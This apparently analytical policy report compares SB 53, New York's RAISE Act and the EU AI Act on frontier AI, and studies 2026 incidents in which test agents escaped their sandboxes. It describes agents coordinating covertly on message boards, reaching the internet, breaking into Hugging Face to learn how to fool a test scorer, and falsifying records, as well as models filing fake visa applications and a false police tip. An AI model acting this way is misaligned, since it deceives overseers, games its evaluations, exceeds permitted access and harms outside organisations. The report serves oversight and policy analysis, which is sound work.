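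A developer that counted only the first run would therefore get the wrong answer in the second case. This mistake could matter because reinforcement learning now takes a substantial share of the computing for many models. SB 53 also does not specify whether to include the computing that another model uses to generate training data, although the Commission's guidelines for the EU's threshold do include it.

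Anthropic would almost certainly still be a frontier developer, because training one model above the threshold is enough. But SB 53 would not require it to publish a risk report when it released a model below the threshold, or to report an incident involving that model. Anthropic publishes system cards for such models anyway, so the public might not notice any difference until a company stopped publishing them. All the models in these examples would be well above the EU's threshold.

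The gap could grow as algorithms become more efficient. Anthropic's scaling policy gives a threefold improvement in efficiency as an example of a normal year. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using about 3.3 × 10^25 a year later, and about 1.1 × 10^25 the year after that. That last figure is only just above even the EU's threshold.

By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update SB 53's definitions. The legislature would have to pass another law to change them, whereas earlier drafts would have let the attorney general do so directly, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The department must also consider whether outsiders could verify that a definition applies to a particular model. Outsiders mostly can't do this now because few developers disclose how much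 computing power they use.

### What companies must publish

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company defines dangerous capabilities, tests for them and reduces the risks. It must also cover outside assessments, the security of unreleased weights, the company's response to incidents and its internal use of models. SB 53 sets almost no minimum standards for these practices. For example, a company must describe how it uses outside assessors, but it could probably comply by explaining that it rarely uses them.

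A company can also change its framework at any time, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. It could therefore relax a rule and release a model before the public learned of the change, though its release report would have to summarise the steps it had taken under the framework.

That report is due by the time the model goes on sale. Every frontier developer must include basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and state how far outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report. Companies may redact trade secrets and information whose publication would endanger security, but they must describe what they removed and keep the full text for five years.

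Companies can also keep their stronger promises out of the compliance framework that SB 53 requires. Anthropic published its framework in December 2025, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. California can fine a company for breaking its framework, but a promise that appears only in a voluntary policy is harder to enforce. The state would probably have to show that the company made a materially false or misleading statement about its risks or how it manages them, and SB 53 excuses statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time.

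The EU requires less public information about risk but more about training data. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of the content they trained on, including the main public datasets and the websites they used most. The summary gives data sizes only in broad ranges, but it covers the subject on which companies in the Foundation Model Transparency Index disclosed least.

Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains one way to meet these duties. A company that signs it agrees to write a safety framework and to send a detailed report on each model to the AI Office, which supervises these models for the European Commission. The company has to publish summaries of these documents only where that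 would help to assess or reduce the risks.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. In 2025 Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

### What only officials see

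Under SB 53, a company can use a model internally for months without publishing anything about it, because the release report is due only when outsiders get access. Giving the model to an outside evaluator does not count as a release. But large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another "reasonable schedule" they choose.

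This requirement is one of the most useful parts of SB 53, because outsiders know least about internal use. The state's emergency officials should at least learn if a company is worried about an unreleased model. But they receive only a summary of the company's assessment, and three months between summaries is a long time. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 and Mythos 5.2 in November. A company could finish a model and use it to help develop the next one before its next summary was due.

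The public cannot request the summaries, because SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* shows that late amendments removed the assessments of internal use from public disclosure. Some secrecy makes sense, since a full account of how a model evades monitoring could help people misuse it, but the public also does not learn which companies have sent a summary.

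Incident reports are confidential too. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of them without naming companies. SB 53 defines most reportable incidents by the death or injury they cause, so many serious break-ins are not reportable.

The EU's rules are weaker on internal use. They apply mainly to models that a company places on the market, and the Act's preamble says they should not apply to a model used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product and do not affect people's rights. Signatories of the Code must assess risks throughout a model's development, including before release. But a company that never intends to sell a model might argue that the rules do not cover it. That would be a serious gap for a model used mainly to build other models.

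Officials also have to rely on companies to recognise when an incident is reportable. The EU's reporting duty depends on how officials interpret one definition in the AI Act, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software to programmers, and LawAI suspects that uncertainty about the rule contributed.

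### Protection for whistleblowers

An employee may be the only person able to tell officials that a company's summary is false. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a violation of the law, or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe what they report but does not have to be right. SB 53 protects reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the authority to investigate, but not to a journalist.

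The protection is fairly strong for the people it covers. An employee who sues must show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have taken the same action without the report. A judge can order a temporary remedy while the case continues, and an employee who wins can recover legal fees. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and tell directors about the reports at least once a quarter, leaving out any director the employee has accused.

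The whistleblower rules also cover models below the computing threshold, because they define catastrophic risk in terms of all "foundation models", which need not have taken 10^26 operations to train. An employee at a frontier developer can therefore report a danger from a smaller Claude model, even though the company would not have to publish a risk report on it.

But the chapter covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer whose job is to speed up training and who notices a danger might not qualify. Late amendments also removed contractors, some of whom may have been well placed to notice the gap in Anthropic's weapons filters. California's general whistleblower law still protects any employee who reports a suspected violation, but it may not protect one who reports a practice that is dangerous but legal.

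This narrow coverage matters because the state has few other ways to learn of a violation. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that enforcement will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. A law that relies so heavily on tips should protect more of the people who could give them.

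New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower chapter, but the state's general whistleblower law protects former employees and many independent contractors. It covers reports of substantial and specific dangers to the public as well as violations of law. Since August 2026, the EU has protected people who report breaches of its AI Act, including contractors and job applicants. It sometimes also protects people who go public after officials fail to act. A researcher in San Francisco might struggle to use either the New York or the EU law.

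### Eight minutes of revenue

The late amendments to SB 53 reduced its largest fine from $10 million to $1 million per violation. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $128,000 a minute. At that rate, it takes in $1 million in just under eight minutes.

Suppose a company could avoid a fine by delaying a new model for one day to finish its tests. If the model would add 10% to revenue, the delay would cost a company of Anthropic's size about $18 million. A company that considered only the money would release the model and pay the fine. But the state could sue over several violations at once, and a listed company would not want to explain to its shareholders why a court had found that it misled the public about a catastrophic risk.

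The EU's fines are large enough to give companies a financial reason to comply. At its latest rate, Anthropic would take in $68 billion in a year, so a 3% fine would be about $2 billion, or 11 days of revenue. That is more than 2,000 times California's largest fine.

However, the EU calculates the maximum fine from the previous financial year's revenue, which favours a fast-growing company. A fine in 2026 would depend on revenue in 2025, when Anthropic took in $1.4 billion in the third quarter. Four such quarters would total $5.6 billion, making the maximum fine $168 million, which the company now earns in about 22 hours. The maximum will be much higher in 2027, when it is based on revenue from 2026.

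### What the authorities have done so far

The EU's AI Office can demand documents, access models to evaluate them, require companies to correct problems and impose fines, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) sets out. Its access can include source code, and it can appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation. A company can be fined just for refusing a request for information, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance, but today's frontier models are newer.

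The AI Office says it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" with companies, and will use its formal powers if these do not resolve its concerns. These talks can fix a problem quickly, but they happen in private. The Office does not appear to have announced a fine or a withdrawal under its new powers so far.

In January 2026 the Commission opened a case against the social network X under a different law, the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The case followed the appearance on X of sexually explicit manipulated images made with xAI's Grok.

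California received its first prominent complaint under SB 53 within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards against deception and sabotage by such a model, and that the company did not appear to have used them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

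OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the report published with the model. It also said that its tests and internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had found no such long-range autonomy, but it had no definitive way to measure this. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks on its own, and that the company should have clarified its rules before the release.

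The Midas Project has the better argument about timing. If a company can explain what its promise meant as it releases the model, it has a great deal of freedom, even if it acts in good faith. But a court might side with OpenAI if the wording really was ambiguous, and SB 53 does not require companies to write precisely. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation and does not appear to have announced any decision on the complaint.

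After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation, and at the end of September he served OpenAI with a subpoena. The California Attorney General's Office said in its announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), that it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. On 16 November the office sued OpenAI's foundation and operating company.

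The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, both much older than today's AI, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, so a breach of SB 53 could in principle support a claim under it. The state alleges, among other things, that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and did not follow its own policies.

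Under the older laws, the state can ask a judge to order OpenAI to change its conduct, whereas SB 53 provides only for fines. However, the fines under the older laws are smaller. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If 80 incidents each counted as one violation by each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000. It could be far higher if the court counted every person OpenAI had misled. The state also wants any profits from the alleged violations.

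The investigation shows how hard it can be to check a company's account. SB 53 gives no official a specific right to inspect a model or read an unredacted framework, so the attorney general had to use general powers of investigation. According to the complaint, which OpenAI may dispute, the company answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

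### Trust but verify

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, gives the strongest defence of California's approach. It argues that lawmakers who act too early may lock in rules that do not work, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 offers a way to avoid both problems by letting companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them. Government bodies can then check the companies' claims and later write better laws.

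This is a reasonable plan for a technology that changes so quickly, and other legislatures have adopted parts of it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from CSIS, another Washington research institute, describes an emerging consensus on requiring companies to publish safety frameworks, with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as well as the laws already passed.

However, SB 53 relies much more on trust than on verification. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' incident reports and may pass them to other authorities, but the law does not require anyone to test a model or compare a company's summary with its records. ARI is right that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance. Singer and colleagues themselves want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models, ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that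 can fully automate AI research.

California also needs staff who understand frontier models. One of the Carnegie report's writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which should help. Another has joined Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI.

New York may do better than California at verification. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, explains that a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers, will have authority to write rules. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the office will enforce some of the duties and the state's attorney general will enforce others. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* adds that the office will evaluate large developers. If companies' reports are vague, the office may be able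 to demand better ones without new legislation, which California would need. The office's effect will depend on its staff and its first rules.

### Can an authority block a model?

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act lets an official stop a company from training, using or releasing a model. A developer could publicly report that its new model posed a serious catastrophic risk and still release the model without breaking SB 53, as long as the report was honest and the developer's own framework allowed the release.

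Legislators in California and New York first passed stricter bills. California's SB 1047, passed in 2024, would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a similar prohibition, but the final version omits it.

EU law comes closest to giving regulators the power to block a model. In serious cases, the AI Office can request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the European market, and the Commission can fine a company that refuses. The threat of a fine would probably be enough to make most companies comply.

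Still, a company can release a model in the EU without the AI Office's approval, and the Office then has to find a problem and build a case. If the Office ordered a withdrawal, the company could still sell the model elsewhere or use it in its own laboratories outside Europe. If the company had published the weights, the Office could make it take down the official copy but could not retrieve copies that people had already downloaded.

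A court could restrict a company's internal development more directly than anything in SB 53 does, for example by ordering it to stop certain tests until it had secured its systems. On 12 November 2026, four non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, asking for court orders to stop practices that they say put the public at risk. Only the attorney general can seek SB 53's fines, so Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on the same older law as the state's case. The plaintiffs must still persuade a judge, and a case of this size could take years.

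## How did these measures work when AI agents broke into other systems in 2026?

Most of these lawsuits and investigations followed a series of break-ins by AI agents in 2026. In the most serious one, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face in July. By then OpenAI had a safety framework, a team of internal experts and a board committee with power over releases, and SB 53 had applied for six months, but none of these prevented the attack.

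### From the first alert to the public announcement

OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now on sale, and of a more capable prototype that the company never intended to release. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must turn a flaw in a program into a working attack. OpenAI switched off the models' usual safeguards to measure their full ability, and it meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another.

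The tasks included 198 that no model had solved, some of which may be impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and many found that they could leave messages for one another on an internal software service. The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8–13 May | Agents in training tried to get around limits on internet access and began leaving each other messages |
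| 26 May | Agents reached the internet, and an OpenAI team saw some of the messages and unauthorised access |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to the agents' activity, but they decided not to stop the test |
| 5 July | After a second alert, staff found that agents had taken control of the internal service, and took it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |
| 8–9 July | Agents set up a new message board and reached the internet again |
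| 10–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe |
| 19 July | A new alert at OpenAI revealed agents attacking the company's own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents with the intrusion and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI told the public |

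The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. They also used four accounts on other companies' services without permission.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI knew about it. OpenAI worked out what had happened only after it found Hugging Face passwords among files its agents had stored elsewhere. When OpenAI warned Hugging Face, it learned that the company had already replaced two of the passwords while responding to the attack.

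In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. But the August report shows that the alert of 19 July came six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, and that it concerned something else the agents were doing.

The decisions of 27 June and 7 July are even harder to defend. By 5 July, OpenAI's staff knew that agents had taken over part of its research systems, and they fixed the flaws they had found. But the managers in charge of security incidents did not understand how important the message board was, and the tests resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) similarly concluded that the company had missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

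Published reports could not have warned anyone, because companies write system cards when they release models, and OpenAI never planned to release the prototype. An ordinary software inspection might have helped. OpenAI had given many agents the same password to the internal service, which let them exchange messages without exploiting any flaw. Someone reviewing the test environment could have objected to the shared password without understanding the model.

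### What the outside review found

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI. The company chose the dates they would cover, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigation did not cover the incidents in May, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems or the company's handling of the crisis. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

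The researchers found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They also corrected OpenAI's July explanation that the agents were trying to steal the answers to the test. METR found that within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the answers. But they believed an automated scorer would read their records and disqualify any that had cheated, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it. OpenAI had never built that check, so the agents could probably have passed by submitting the answers.

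OpenAI's own report, published the same day, still described the attack as an attempt to find solutions. The difference matters because an agent that tries to deceive its assessor is more worrying than one that looks up an answer. Outsiders needed the agents' transcripts to discover this, and only OpenAI could provide them.

METR wrote in a footnote that a review might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this concern had affected some of its decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. It stood by its conclusions, but the footnote is direct evidence that the need for access can influence even an unpaid reviewer.

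Even with the two reports, outsiders cannot tell how clearly OpenAI told the agents what was off limits. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that the company had not published the exact instructions it gave them.

### More incidents come to light

OpenAI's announcement led other companies to search their own records. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during hacking tests. GovTech's *Anthropic Discloses Three Unauthorized AI Cyber Intrusions* reports that neither Anthropic nor the organisations had noticed the break-ins at the time. In August Anthropic found a fourth case, which dated from January. Meta also disclosed that one of its models had hacked a real company during a safety test.

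The causes varied. Anthropic's models already had internet access because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the same partner built the tests in all four cases. AISI had deliberately connected its test to the internet, and Scientific American reports that GPT-5.6 Sol took a couple of unauthorised actions there, as did Mythos 5.

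In early September, independent researchers called the Nightingale Collective revealed an earlier episode that OpenAI had not made public. OpenAI's agents had spent about two months in the spring using a nearly abandoned German programming wiki as a message board, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks, according to a Reuters report quoted by Willison.

Satter and Seetharaman, also of Reuters, then found that the agents had used more than ten other websites in this way. They drew on six sets of investigators' work and said the behaviour fell short of hacking and was in some ways closer to spam. But Fortune reported that the researcher Kenneth DeGraff had found agents searching the web for exposed passwords to other people's software accounts and using them.

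On 25 September, OpenAI said that its agents had also read public information on two Securities and Exchange Commission sites, as well as Census Bureau data, in unexpected ways. It found no sign that they had entered accounts or changed anything. The same day, the research lab Transluce reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried a simple hack on an Education Department site and failed (Huamani and Burke, 2026, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*). Transluce also found suspicious activity on several states' sites, but could not clearly attribute all of it to OpenAI.

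Two weeks later, Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form, one in May and 19 in August. The department had not processed any of them. An Anthropic model had also sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder.

### Why the break-in did not count under SB 53

SB 53 requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to California. An incident qualifies if it meets any one of the law's four criteria.

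| Part of the definition | Did the July events meet it? |
|---|---|
| "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights" that results in death or bodily injury | No. OpenAI reported no theft of weights and no injuries |
| "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | No. The harm was far below 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage |
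| "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" | In part. OpenAI lost control of the agents, but nobody was hurt |
| A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" | Arguably, but this part has two further conditions |

The fourth part comes closest. METR found that the agents falsified small parts of some of their own records. OpenAI replied that the attempts it had seen did not alter the logs that its scorers and monitors ultimately read, and that there was little evidence of agents trying to fool human reviewers. The agents tried to deceive something OpenAI had built, but it is unclear whether an automated test scorer counts as part of the developer's "controls or monitoring".

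The deception must also take place outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI, so this exclusion probably does not apply. The deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Hundreds of agents cooperating to break into a company might meet that condition, but OpenAI could reply that the agents were only after a test score.

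California concluded that the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The legislature had made this outcome more likely through late amendments, which, according to a California State Assembly analysis, limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that actually result in harm.

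A broader definition would not necessarily have protected Hugging Face. SB 53 normally gives a developer 15 days after discovering an incident to report it. If the activity behind the 27 June alert had counted as an incident, the deadline would have been 12 July, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face's systems. The report would also have gone confidentially to the Office of Emergency Services, whose staff would have had to understand it and warn others within hours.

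On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to cover models still in training or testing, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI defined these incidents as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information.

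The break-in at Hugging Face would clearly meet this definition. The visa applications and the false murder tip probably would not, because the models used channels open to anyone. The agents' takeover of OpenAI's own internal service would not meet it either, even though it was the best warning of what was coming. OpenAI did, however, separately ask for stronger security rules throughout development.

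The legislature's session ended ten days after OpenAI made its request, and California does not appear to have amended SB 53 since. The state's attorney general instead investigated and sued OpenAI. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, which the governor vetoed, would have covered the incident.

### Washington makes reporting "not optional"

The White House reacted most strongly to Anthropic's visa applications. On 9 October the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that President Trump created to deal with advanced AI, announced that all AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair any harm. They also warned that the Force would not tolerate "delayed notification" (full statement in Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*).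 Anthropic had discovered the incidents in late September and told the Force about them on the day of the statement.

The statement cited no law. It relied on the government's general responsibility to protect its systems and the public, and on a memorandum of understanding with the companies, presumably the voluntary accord they had signed ten days earlier. It also specified no consequences for a company that kept quiet. A company might still obey to avoid losing government contracts or goodwill, but a court would have little to enforce.

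The Force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force asked the president's science advisers to study AI's risks, with "model control and accountability" as one of three subjects. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, is to build a system through which companies would give the government early warning of breaches. The Force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting.

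That same month, three federal bodies, CAISSI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published advice on handling such incidents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten practices, including three that OpenAI needed in June: restricting communication between agents, deciding in advance what counts as serious, and building ways to shut agents down quickly.

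The guidance defines a "control incident" much more broadly than SB 53 defines a critical safety incident. A control incident occurs whenever agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's rules, controls or security, even if nobody is hurt and nobody outside the company is affected. The guidance defines these incidents by their source, the AI system, and cybersecurity incidents by their target, a computer system or its information. An agent that submits a false visa application can therefore cause a control incident without causing a cybersecurity incident.

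Under this definition, OpenAI would have had a control incident by 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. But the ninth practice, notifying the government, is voluntary, like the others. Two parts of the same administration therefore contradicted each other in the same month about whether companies had to report incidents.

CAISSI's position is also uncertain. It is supposed to be an independent part of the Commerce Department, but the White House recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office as well, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). If political staff can influence the centre's judgements, companies and the public will have less reason to trust its tests.

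The Federal Trade Commission has firmer legal powers than the Force. In mid-October, CBS News reported, the commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. Axios later reported that it was demanding testimony from Anthropic executives. The commission can ask a court to enforce these demands, and federal law already prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. It usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of that general ban, but it can obtain an order against the company and seek fines if the company violates the order. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the commission, also helps lead the Force.

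### Bad security or loss of control?

Thallam (2026) argues in the Lawfare article *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* that the incidents happened because the companies ran faulty test environments, not because the models outsmarted them. Thallam also argues that cybersecurity standards that are years old would have prevented the incidents.

Engineers have long known that they should give each program only the access it needs and keep risky systems apart. But Anthropic's partner left a test connected to the internet, and OpenAI let agents share a password and continued testing after two alerts. Strict separation could have contained OpenAI's agents even though they used previously unknown flaws.

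Faulty security made the attack possible, but it does not explain why the agents attacked. METR found that agents joined in even though they recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. OpenAI found that during one training run, the prototype had become more likely to probe off-limits systems because doing so sometimes earned it a reward. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company considered the break-in as much a failure of alignment as of security.

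"Loss of control" can also overstate what happened. The agents were trying to pass a test, and OpenAI stopped the tests once it understood the problem. By 25 July it had stopped all use of the prototype. In early experiments after the attack, OpenAI also found that adding the instructions and software it uses in its products could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise systems during ExploitGym. This is good news for customers, but OpenAI made the measurement itself, and the most capable models often run inside the company without those protections.

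Thallam's explanation fits Anthropic's break-ins better than OpenAI's. It fits the visa applications and the murder tip least well, because the models used public channels and stronger passwords would not have stopped them. The two views also call for different audits. If bad security was the whole problem, an auditor could check network settings and access rules. If training also taught the models to ignore limits, the auditor would need the training records and the agents' written reasoning, which companies guard much more closely.

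Both views support compulsory reporting, and Thallam suggests that Congress could introduce it.

### What outsiders could find out for themselves

Outsiders did best when the agents left traces on other people's computers. Hugging Face detected the intruders itself, and its records included the address of an OpenAI system, so it might eventually have identified them without OpenAI's help. Volunteers found the German wiki and many of the other message boards because anyone could read them.

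Only OpenAI could reveal what had happened inside its research systems, including the first attempts in May, the two alerts and the decision to carry on. Three organisations had not noticed that Anthropic's models had broken into their systems, so only Anthropic could tell them. Anthropic also had to tell the State Department who was behind the visa applications, about five months after the first one was made.

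Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, asked in September whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress while answering the European Union. If it did, that was probably because the EU can fine a company for refusing to provide information. SB 53 gives California no similar power over incidents outside the law's definition of a reportable incident. A developer that discovered another break-in like the one at Hugging Face could therefore keep it secret without violating SB 53's reporting rule, as long as nobody was hurt and the state interpreted the definition as it did in July.

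## Why does regulation of AI companies fall short?

California could have had a law that covered the attack on Hugging Face. Its legislature passed a stricter bill in 2024, and SB 53 started out stronger than the version the governor signed. Lobbying is part of the reason the final law was weaker. But lawmakers were also writing rules for accidents that had not happened, relied on the companies for many of their facts, and had to worry that the federal government or the courts would overturn the law. Legislators faced similar problems with older technologies, and in some industries they largely overcame them.

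### Too early or too late

A government can steer a new technology most easily while few people depend on it, but nobody knows then what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, customers, employees and investors depend on the technology and resist change. *The social control of technology* (Collingridge, 1980) called this the "dilemma of control". Chesterman (2023) applied it to AI and concluded that the main question is when to regulate a new technology rather than whether to regulate it.

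The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT came out. The draft concentrated on risky uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. Most of the duties for high-risk uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amendment took effect that postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

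The EU had a respectable reason for the delay, because the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late. But businesses and several governments had also complained about the cost. The EU had acted too early to foresee chatbots, and five years later it faced an industry with enough support to help win a postponement. (The rules for frontier models kept to their schedule.)

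Collingridge preferred decisions that are easy to reverse, and did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. Parson (2016), in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, similarly suggests imposing some controls before anyone knows exactly which are needed, then tightening or loosening them as evidence arrives. Legislators would have to let a technically competent agency decide some of what the law covers. The EU did this with its computing threshold, which the Commission can change without a new act. Parson admits that such powers move decisions from elected politicians to experts, which raises questions about accountability.

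### Regulators know less than the companies

Even an expert agency needs information to regulate AI companies. IFP, a Washington think tank, describes a large information gap between these companies and the US government. Companies keep much of what they know secret because of competition, and briefings for policymakers are infrequent and "sanitized". Weeks after Anthropic released its hacking-capable model Claude Mythos to selected users, the federal agency that defends critical infrastructure still had no access to it.

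Uncertainty also tends to favour whoever wants to go ahead. Parson cites a 1993 article on fisheries, where nobody knows exactly how many fish a fleet can safely catch. Political pressure leads officials to accept the most optimistic estimates, so the fleet catches too many. An inconclusive safety test similarly lets an AI company choose the answer that suits it, and an official without independent evidence will struggle to object.

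CAISI, the government's testing centre, is supposed to supply that evidence. It received $10 million in 2026, as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Anthropic's third-quarter operating expenses were almost $8 million an hour. The other figures below come from IFP, FedScoop and the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026).

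| Annual funding for CAISSI | Amount | Time Anthropic takes to spend it |
|---|---|---|
| Regular budget for 2026 | $10 million | 1.3 hours |
| Budget plus its share of a government loan | $15 million | 1.9 hours |
| House bill approved in committee | $20 million | 2.5 hours |
| White House request for 2027 | $27 million | 3.4 hours |
| IFP's estimate of what it needs | $84 million | 11 hours |
| The same share of government spending as in Britain | $850 million | 4.5 days |

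CAISSI could not hire many people with its current budget. IFP puts the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so $10 million would pay for 28 of them and leave nothing for computing. Anthropic had roughly 5,000 employees in June, according to Mentat's *The first frontier lab files* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress in July that the experts CAISSI needs can easily earn more in the private sector. He wants to recruit them for temporary "tours of duty". They would bring current knowledge, but they might soon want a job at a company they had tested.

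Britain shows that a government can do better than the United States has. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic's system card for Mythos and Fable and OpenAI's for GPT-5.6 both list several vulnerabilities that AISI found, but none that CAISI found.

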